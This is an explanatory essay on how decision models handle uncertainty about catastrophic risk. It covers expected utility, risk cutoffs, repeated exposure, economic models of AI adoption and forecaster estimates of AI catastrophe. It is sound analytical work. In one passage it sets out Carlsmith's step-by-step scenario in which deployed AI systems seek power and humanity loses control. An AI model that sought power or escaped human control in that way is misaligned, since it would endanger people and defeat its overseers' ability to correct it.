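# How decision models represent uncertainty about catastrophic risk

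## What does it mean to be uncertain about a risk?

Decision theory is the study of how an actor should choose when the result depends on facts the actor does not know. Game theory extends it to cases where the result also depends on what other actors choose. Both apply when companies, states and regulators decide whether to deploy a powerful new technology that might cause a catastrophe whose probability nobody has measured. A catastrophe here means a loss so large and lasting that the actor cannot recover and choose again. An actor may know the probability of a catastrophe but not whether it will happen, or may not know the probability either. Some economists hold that certain events have no probability at all.

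### The parts of a decision

A decision model contains an actor, the options open to that actor, and the possible states of the world, which are the facts outside the actor's control that affect the result. An option and a state together produce an outcome. Each outcome has a payoff, or utility, a number for how good it is by the actor's lights, and each state has a probability that expresses the actor's belief. Expected utility theory ranks the options from these ingredients. For each option A, multiply the utility of every possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome under A, and add up the products:

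EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The theory recommends the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. Changing the utilities from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. A decision model therefore has to specify how much worse a catastrophe is than the alternatives, on a scale that also measures the gains, rather than only ranking it last. The scale's zero point and unit can be chosen freely, because adding a constant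 to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number never changes the advice.

The formula doesn't specify what the probabilities represent. Many theorists interpret them as degrees of belief, while others have interpreted them as objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel. For a technology that nobody has deployed before, there are no past cases from which to estimate an objective chance, so the actor usually has only degrees of belief.

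### Chance and ignorance

Suppose someone buys a second-hand car without an inspection. This model fails to start on one winter morning in a hundred if its battery is sound, and on one in five if the battery is worn. The buyer does not know whether the battery is worn or whether the car will start on Tuesday. A mechanic can check the battery in ten minutes, but even then can only give odds on whether the car will start.

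A buyer who doesn't know the condition of a battery has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which evidence, such as an inspection, could reduce. Even after the inspection, the buyer can't be sure the battery will work on a given day. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance that remains even when the true probability is known. For a catastrophe, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about how large the risk is, and research can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty can be reduced only by changing the thing itself, such as by replacing the battery.

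The line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is not firm. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Car trouble that seems random to a driver, for example, might well be predictable to a mechanic with finer instruments. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, argues that all uncertainty relevant to a decision is ultimately epistemic, because even the "physical" chances in a model are the decision maker's own way of describing how the world varies. He still keeps the distinction for practical reasons, because it lets decision makers first evaluate each option under every probability model they consider possible, then combine those evaluations according to how much they believe each model.

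Engineers do much the same. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) points out that when engineers estimate the wind load on a building, the wind is random, but the statistics that describe it come from limited records. The paper calls this "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". Earthquake analysts have a formal procedure for separating the layers, and according to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, much, if not most, of the work goes into the epistemic layer.

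### When there are no odds to know

The car buyer could put figures on both doubts, but Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that people in business often cannot. He used "risk" for cases where people know, by calculation or from statistics, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. An insurer can pool thousands of house fires and treat the losses as a running cost, which is why Knight could write that a measurable risk is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He drew the distinction to explain profit, which he thought arose from unmeasurable uncertainty.

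Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked matters by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He considered the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention the most uncertain, and wrote of them, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, and that they behave as if they had a proper calculation of probabilities and advantages to rely on.

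Present-day writers use "Knightian uncertainty" for a situation in which an actor can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) distinguishes "bounded" uncertainty, where the actor can only place a probability within a range, such as 10% to 20%, from "pure" uncertainty, where it cannot give even a range. Ignorance is worse still, because the actor does not know what kinds of harm are possible. Decision theorists often use "ambiguity" for any situation in which an actor cannot settle on one probability for an outcome.

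Scholars disagree about whether Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman followed the statistician L. J. Savage in rejecting the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that people can be treated as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Anyone who boards an aeroplane or takes a dangerous job, for example, reveals something about the odds they accept. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and that this does not show that the dogs are well informed. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that artificial intelligence will produce horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

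Friedman's and Sunstein's positions are closer than they look, because Friedman is describing what choices reveal and Sunstein is asking what the evidence supports. A regulator that approves a technology has in effect treated its risk as tolerable, whether or not it had grounds for doing so. Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare and that regulators can put at least a range of probabilities on most problems. The remaining practical disagreement is over how wide a range the evidence justifies and how to make decisions given that range.

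### What an actor may be unsure of

An actor may be uncertain about the probability of catastrophe, but a single probability can leave out how the risk depends on time. Where exposure continues, the actor also needs the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. A 5% chance repeated independently sixty times adds up to about 95%, whereas a 5% chance that depends on one unknown fact, fixed at the outset, stays at 5% however long the actor waits. A participant in *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argues that multiplying out a repeated risk in forecasts of AI disaster is correct only under fairly specific conditions. An actor may be confident of the 5% and still not know which of the two cases applies.

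Some technologies grow more powerful gradually and may be harmless up to a point. The actor may be unsure at what capability level danger begins, and must then decide how far to go. The actor may also be unsure how large the loss would be. Sunstein argues that regulators can sometimes crudely weigh costs and benefits without probabilities, but only if they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, which they may be unable to do when the losses are of very different kinds.

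The last unknown is how well safety work reduces the risk. Aven and Zio (2010) recount in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* that nuclear plant designers used to pick the worst accidents they found credible and build barriers against them, believing that a plant that withstood these accidents could withstand any credible one. The first full-scale probabilistic assessment of a nuclear installation, in the 1970s, undermined that belief by showing that the accidents designers had planned for were not necessarily the ones that contributed most to the risk. The barriers could also fail, and analysts began to estimate their reliability.

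### A loss that ends the game

A shop that orders the wrong coats loses money, but it can use the sales figures to choose different coats next winter, and a good season can make up for a bad one. After a catastrophe, the actor has no later decisions in which to use what it learned and no later gains to offset the loss. In a one-shot model, the payoff for catastrophe must therefore also include the loss of everything the actor would have gained from its future choices.

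This weakens one common defence of expected utility. Some supporters argue that maximising it gives good results over a long series of choices, but that gives little support to an actor who may not survive the first choice. Their other main defence is unaffected because it does not require repeated choices. It rests on a proof that anyone whose preferences meet a full set of consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

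Knight saw the same difficulty, but his treatment of it doesn't fit well with how later writers use his name. He wrote that in an isolated decision, people act the same whether or not the chance is measurable, because they express their estimate as a probability and feel about it as they would about any other. He thought that where objective odds enter the calculation, a sensible person would hardly ever regard a case as wholly isolated, except when the decision puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. A catastrophe is such a case. Read literally, Knight's chapter gives no special reason to stop using probabilities when everything is at stake, although it gives no assurance that the estimate will be any good.

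### Four ways to write the uncertainty down

An actor has to choose how to represent its uncertainty in a model. Aven and Zio count five families of methods in engineering, several of which are variations on a range. Four ways of representing uncertainty are enough for most decisions about catastrophe.

| Representation | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | Enough evidence or judgement to settle on one figure | How well the evidence supports the figure, and how far new evidence might move it |
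| A probability distribution over possible risk levels | A list of possible levels and a weight for each | Doubt about the weights, and any level missing from the list |
| A set of priors: a range of probability assignments, all of which the actor regards as admissible | A judgement about which assignments to admit | Any weighting of one assignment against another |
| A worst-case bound | A view of the worst level or scenario that is still credible | How likely the worst case is, and everything milder |

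The standard theory requires a single probability for a risk, and some critics object to this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory. A probability distribution over risk levels addresses part of the objection because it distinguishes an actor who has good evidence for 3% from one who is torn between 1% and 20%. Aven and Zio call the engineering version the "probability of frequency" approach, in which the frequency represents aleatory uncertainty and the probability assigned to each possible frequency represents epistemic uncertainty.

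Critics object that the weights may have little evidence behind them. When knowledge is poor, people affected by a decision may not accept a distribution based on a few analysts' judgement, and may prefer a description that adds no assumptions beyond the evidence. A set of priors partly provides this, but different priors in the set can make different options look best, so the actor needs a further rule to choose between them.

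Regulators have long used worst-case bounds because they require so little information. An older National Academies report describes how a group at the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated a "plausible upper bound" for the risk from a suspected carcinogen and usually took the lower bound to be zero. Aven and Zio object that the choice of a worst case is partly arbitrary, since analysts can nearly always imagine something worse. Rules based on very unlikely scenarios can also be needlessly strict.

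### The deployment example

A small numerical example makes these ideas easier to compare. Its figures keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of any real technology's risk.

An actor decides once whether to deploy a technology. Deploying yields 1 if all goes well and −20 in a catastrophe. Not deploying yields 0. The technology is of either a low-risk kind, with a 1% chance of catastrophe if deployed, or a high-risk kind, with a 20% chance. The actor cannot tell which kind it has, and gives the high-risk kind a probability of 10%. There are four possible states:

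| Kind of technology | Would deployment cause a catastrophe? | Probability | Payoff from deploying | Payoff from not deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | No | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-risk | Yes | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | −20 | 0 |
| High-risk | No | 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.080 | 1 | 0 |
| High-risk | Yes | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020 | −20 | 0 |

Adding the two catastrophe rows gives a mean risk of 0.029, or 2.9%. The mean risk is the average of the possible probabilities of catastrophe, weighted by how likely the actor thinks each one is. More than two thirds of it comes from the high-risk kind, which the actor thinks is improbable.

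The 1% and the 20% are aleatory probabilities, while the 10% is epistemic, so a good test of the technology could move it towards 0% or 100%. No test could bring the risk below 1%, since even the low-risk kind sometimes ends in catastrophe. Among the payoffs, only the −20 is a substantive assumption, because the 0 and the 1 just set the scale. The −20 means that the actor considers a catastrophe twenty times as bad as a success is good. It also treats the loss as finite, which not everyone would accept.

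The example assumes there are only two kinds of technology, though in reality there may be many, or one that nobody has thought of. It also assumes that not deploying is safe and that no rival deploys instead. Finally, it treats the 10% as a firm belief. An actor that could defend only a range for that figure would have a set of priors, and one that trusted only the ceiling would plan for 20%.

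## When is the average risk enough for a decision, and when does the spread matter?

The actor in the deployment example thinks the risk is either 1% or 20%, with a mean of 2.9%. An actor that maximises expected utility and decides only once needs only the mean. The spread matters when the actor runs the same unknown risk repeatedly, and in a few other cases.

### The risk cutoff

Let B be the gain from a successful deployment and L the size of the loss in a catastrophe, both relative to not deploying. If the probability of catastrophe is p, then

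EU(deploy) = (1 − p) × B − p × L = B − p × (B + L)

Not deploying yields 0, so the two options tie when p × (B + L) equals B. This gives the risk cutoff, the probability of catastrophe above which deploying is worse than not deploying:

p* = B / (B + L)

In the deployment example, whose figures are illustrative, B is 1 and L is 20, so the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The mean risk of 2.9% is below it, and the expected value of deploying is 0.971 × 1 − 0.029 × 20 = 0.391. Deploying would still be worthwhile if the actor raised its probability for the high-risk kind from 10% to almost 20%, or if it kept the 10% and considered a catastrophe up to about 33 times as bad as a success is good.

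### Why the spread drops out of a one-off choice

In the formula for EU(deploy), the probability p appears once, multiplied by a constant, so expected utility falls linearly as p rises. Averaging expected utility over several possible values of p therefore gives the same result as calculating it at the average p. Deploying the low-risk kind is worth 0.79 and deploying the high-risk kind is worth −3.2. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.391, the same as for an actor that knows the risk is exactly 2.9%. An actor that gives a 97.1% chance to the technology being harmless and a 2.9% chance to its being certain to cause a catastrophe also gets 0.391.

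Expected utility theory accounts for caution through the payoffs, here by setting the catastrophe at −20. It has no separate penalty for uncertainty about a probability, so not knowing the risk gives a cautious actor no further reason to mark deployment down. The result assumes that the payoffs are the same for both kinds of technology.

### Running the same unknown risk repeatedly

Suppose the actor commits to ten rounds of deployment with the same technology, and each round carries the same unknown risk. The actor survives all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if the technology is the low-risk kind, and 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, if it is the high-risk kind. The weighted average is 82.5%. If the actor knew the risk was 2.9% in every round, its chance of survival would be 0.971¹⁰, or 74.5%.

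| Rounds | Survival if the risk is 1% or 20% | Survival if the risk is known to be 2.9% | Steady risk per round that would match the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 94.3% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 82.5% | 74.5% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 32.9% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

If 900 actors in this position hold the low-risk kind of technology and 100 hold the high-risk kind, about 814 of the first group and about 11 of the second survive ten rounds. The high-risk technologies destroy most of their holders early. The average risk per round falls only because nearly all the remaining actors hold the low-risk kind, not because any technology becomes safer.

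The chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is a straight line in p when n is 1 and a convex (upward-bending) curve when n is larger. The average of a convex curve over several points is higher than its value at the average point (Jensen's inequality). For two rounds, the gap is exactly the variance of p, a standard measure of spread. In the example, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.19², or about 0.003, which is the difference between 94.6% and 94.3% in the table.

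The spread can change the decision as well as the odds. Suppose the actor gains 1 for each round it survives, and a catastrophe brings a loss of 40 instead of 20 and ends the sequence. A single round is then worth −0.189 whether the actor knows the risk is 2.9% or is unsure whether it is 1% or 20%, with an average of 2.9%, so it should refuse. Ten rounds are worth about −1.7 if the actor knows the risk, but about +1.9 if it is unsure. The unsure actor should refuse one round but accept ten, because the gains accumulate if the technology is low-risk, while the catastrophe can happen only once.

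These results depend on the unknown risk being the same in every round. If the kind of technology were chosen at random before each round, with the same 10% probability of the high-risk kind, the probability of surviving all ten rounds would go back to 74.5%.

### The parallel with uncertain discount rates

Economists know this effect from work on discounting, the practice of giving less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how to value events centuries away when nobody knows what the interest rate will be. He proposed averaging the discount factors (the present values of one future dollar) rather than the rates. For example, the right rate for a payment due in 100 years might be 1% or 5%, with equal odds. Under continuous compounding, a dollar of that payment is worth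 about 37 cents today at 1% and less than one cent at 5%. The average is about 19 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only 5 cents.

As the horizon lengthens, scenarios with high interest rates contribute almost nothing to the average discount factor, and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one. The argument about repeated rounds is the same, with the hazard rate in place of the interest rate and the chance of survival in place of the discount factor. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, made this connection for rewards that might never arrive. A known, constant hazard rate justifies discounting by the same proportion for each unit of delay. People in experiments instead discount as if the hazard rate fell with delay, and averaging over an uncertain hazard rate at the outset produces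 the same pattern.

Weitzman's result also needs the uncertainty to persist. *Discounting the Distant Future*, a working paper from 2000, supports lower rates for the distant future provided that the path of the interest rate is both uncertain and highly correlated over time. The idea has influenced policy. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, note that the UK and France have adopted discount rates that fall as the time horizon lengthens.

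### Other cases where the mean is not enough

If the actor can learn about the risk before it commits, or stop partway, it can go ahead only if the risk turns out to be low. Information is therefore more valuable when the spread is wide than when it is narrow around the same mean. Under ambiguity, the actor cannot settle on weights for the low-risk and high-risk cases, so it has no single mean to compare with the cutoff. When the actor has strategic rivals, the probability of catastrophe depends on what they do, which depends on their own beliefs about the risk.

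### How preferences set the cutoff

In a one-off choice, then, an actor needs only the mean risk and the cutoff, and the cutoff depends on how it values gains against losses. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, worked out cutoffs for advanced AI. In his main model, a society either never adopts the AI and grows at 2% a year, or adopts it and grows at 10% a year after a one-time risk that everyone dies. He sets the utility of being dead at zero. The loss is then everything people would have enjoyed without the AI, and the gain is whatever the AI adds to that. Substituting these into B/(B + L) gives his formula:

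cutoff = 1 − (welfare without the AI) / (welfare with the AI)

The result depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit, but when γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. Jones calibrates the model so that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000 against $40,000. With γ at 2, an average American's utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth could make a year of life only a sixth better.

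| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 4.9% cutoff for γ = 2 happens to be close to the 4.8% in the deployment example. A society facing a mean risk of 2.9% should go ahead if γ is 2 and refuse if γ is 3, although both values are common in economics. Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption changes the cutoff little at either value, because of the ceiling. Ordinary growth also lowers the cutoff, because it would bring people part of the way to the ceiling without the AI. For γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption is one in seven if the economy would otherwise stand still, and half that, 7.1%, if it would otherwise grow at 2%.

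*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion. When curvature is above one, a planner should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At or below one, the planner should tolerate much more, and the amount depends more on the growth rate. The agreement between these models suggests that the result doesn't depend on the details of Jones's set-up, but it is weaker support than it looks because they use the same family of utility functions.

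### How long to run a risky technology

Jones also has a simpler model in which society chooses how long to run the AI, with each year adding 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. Society should keep running it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Here that ratio is 10, and the value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. Under log utility the value rises slowly, so the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2 the value rises faster, so the best plan is to run the AI for only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

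If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio drops to 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures and that real uncertainty surely covers both. A society that considers the two figures equally likely can still use their average reasonably well. With log utility, the same model gives a best run of about 7.5 years, compared with 6.7 years if the risk is known to be 1.5%. This illustrative calculation, which is not in Jones's paper, again shows the effect of repeated exposure, but the effect is small because the run is short and the two risks are close together.

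Jones's model leaves out growth without AI. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a forum post on Jones's paper, adds 2% annual growth for the years when the AI is off. In one case, this shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, because people give up less by switching it off.

### When the technology also saves lives

The cutoffs rise sharply if AI also makes people live longer. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Jones describes the reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk, because a person who wants to stay alive cares about the total chance of dying, whatever the cause.

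Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce mortality, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster. He therefore also considers a world with a fixed number of births a year and no discounting, where doubling lifespans would still justify an extinction risk of up to 50%. Jones calls it unappealing that log utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, and the 50% figure seems almost as hard to accept.

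### How much to spend on reducing the risk

An actor that has decided to go ahead with a technology can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks what share of national income should go to reducing its risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of that to spend depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk.

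In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over a decade, and at most half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. This calculation is purely selfish and puts no value on future generations. If the initial risk were only 0.1%, or if safety spending were a fifth as effective, the best budget would be zero.

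Jones handles uncertainty by running the model ten million times with different inputs. He draws the initial risk uniformly from 0% to 2% and also varies the share of that risk that can be removed, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It is zero in about a third of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65%.

Jones's 8.1% is the average of the best budgets from runs that each assume society already knows the true inputs, so it is not the budget an uncertain society should choose. Suppose society thinks the initial risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, with everything else at the baseline. The best budget would be zero if the risk were 0% and 23.2% of GDP if it were 2%, which average to 11.6%. But society has to pick one budget before it knows which risk is real. Its expected utility is linear in the initial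 risk, so only the mean of 1% matters, and the right budget is the baseline 15.8%.

The spread does matter when the uncertainty is about how well the spending works. Each extra year's worth of GDP removes a fixed fraction of the remaining removable risk, so effectiveness compounds much as survival does over repeated rounds. Jones's simulation is more useful as evidence that large budgets are optimal under many assumptions than as a way to choose one budget under uncertainty.

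### What a single loss figure hides

The cutoff and the best budget both depend on the number assigned to the loss. The deployment example uses −20 for both kinds of technology, but a more dangerous technology might also cause worse catastrophes. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 50 with the high-risk kind and 20 with the low-risk kind. The average loss, weighted by how likely each kind is, is 23, and using it in the formula gives deploying a value of 0.304. The correct value is −0.209, because most catastrophes would come from the high-risk kind. The actor should therefore not deploy, even though the mean risk is still 2.9%. Gains can also vary with the risk. Jones thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in a world where it brings enormous growth.

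A single figure also doesn't settle whether a loss that falls on everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's first paper treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. When Jones also counts as many future people as there are people alive today, the best safety budget rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. All of these calculations require L to be finite, which is doubtful if the worst losses have no known limit.

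People also differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Extra income is worth more to the poor, so in Jones's model they should accept more risk than the rich for the same growth. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

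A company may also face a different loss from everyone else, even if it has the same attitude to risk. If a company in the deployment example receives the whole gain of 1 but bears only a quarter of the loss, its cutoff is 1/6, or about 17%, rather than 4.8%. At a mean risk of 10%, deploying would be worth +0.4 to the company but −1.1 once everyone's losses are included. The company and its regulator could therefore disagree about whether to deploy even if they agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

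## How can an actor form and revise a belief about a catastrophe that has never happened?

An actor can calculate its risk cutoff from what it stands to gain and lose, but it must estimate the mean risk separately. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire by counting past fires. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the count is zero, and a count of zero is likely early on whether the risk is one in fifty or one in a billion. The actor therefore starts with a prior, a belief based on other grounds, and revises it into a posterior as it observes test results, safe years and near misses.

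### Reference classes and causal models

A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to the new one for their frequency to serve as an estimate. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it. They grant that the problem is one of degree, because other events also lack a clear reference class. In an example they take from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and each class gives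 a different starting frequency.

A causal model can replace missing history if the mechanism is well understood. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. For AI, the philosopher Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger down into six steps up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

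- People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways (65%).
- This grows until humanity has lost control (40%).
- The loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

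The product is about 5%. Someone who halved each of the first five figures would get 0.16%, so moderate disagreements about the steps compound into a large one about the result. The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. It is mainly useful for finding the step on which two people disagree.

### What forecasters say

Every figure in Carlsmith's chain is a judgement, and many analysts ask experts for the final probability directly. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks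 by 2030, the median estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The two groups differed more over AI. For a later project, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

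| Exercise | Event | By | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |
| 2022 tournament | AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% |
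| 2026 panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about the smallest of these events, so general optimism about AI among superforecasters doesn't explain the gap between the two groups over extinction. The 2026 panellists disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

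Estimates of catastrophic risk depend at least as much on how "catastrophic" is defined as on who answers. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. That is compatible with an estimate of 0.08% for the death of a tenth of humanity, which is a much higher threshold.

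The published results of these exercises are medians, but an actor that maximises expected utility needs a mean. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Suppose an actor in the deployment example consults three advisers who put the risk of deployment at 0.25%, 3% and 12%, and trusts them equally. The median is 3%, below the cutoff of 4.8%, but the mean is 5.1%, above it. High estimates affect a mean the most, and the tournament's high estimates were very high. According to a comment on the forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

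An actor deciding whether to deploy needs two probabilities of catastrophe, one if it deploys and one if it does not. Most surveys ask for a single figure that already includes whatever the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the problem with an asteroid. If everyone expects a successful deflection, the forecast risk is close to zero, but someone still needs to deflect the asteroid. The reader doubts that anyone can define a comparable no-intervention baseline for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The panel's two scenarios help by separating fast progress from slow, but they don't isolate the effect of any one actor's choice.

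### Are the numbers good enough to act on?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They argue that without a reference class or a reliable model, the figures are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also argue that a state owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch is not an adequate one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can reveal skill at estimating very small risks. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% reliability that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and around a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading probabilities against results. Underestimating a risk is easy to detect, because the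 logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure between a low and a high figure therefore has a reason to report the high one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts.

The short-range evidence partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results give no reason to prefer one group's extinction estimate to the other's. This also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's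 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that opinions can also change, since both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. Greater impact does not necessarily mean greater danger, but the 2026 panel judged catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely under rapid progress, so evidence about progress has some bearing on the risk.

The main reply follows from Friedman's argument that a choice implies a probability even if nobody states one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without large statistical trials to support them. The paper argues that decision makers have to work with imprecise and contested judgements when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the related point that if nobody can estimate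 the risk, the two writers cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary.

Neither argument shows that any published estimate deserves much trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about justification still holds. They propose instead choosing policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader also asks that these policies do good if the risk is high, which is a harder test.

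### Imagining the catastrophe first

Surveys yield estimates only for events that someone has thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined and those that "God alone knows". It proposes a routine for moving events from the third group into the second.

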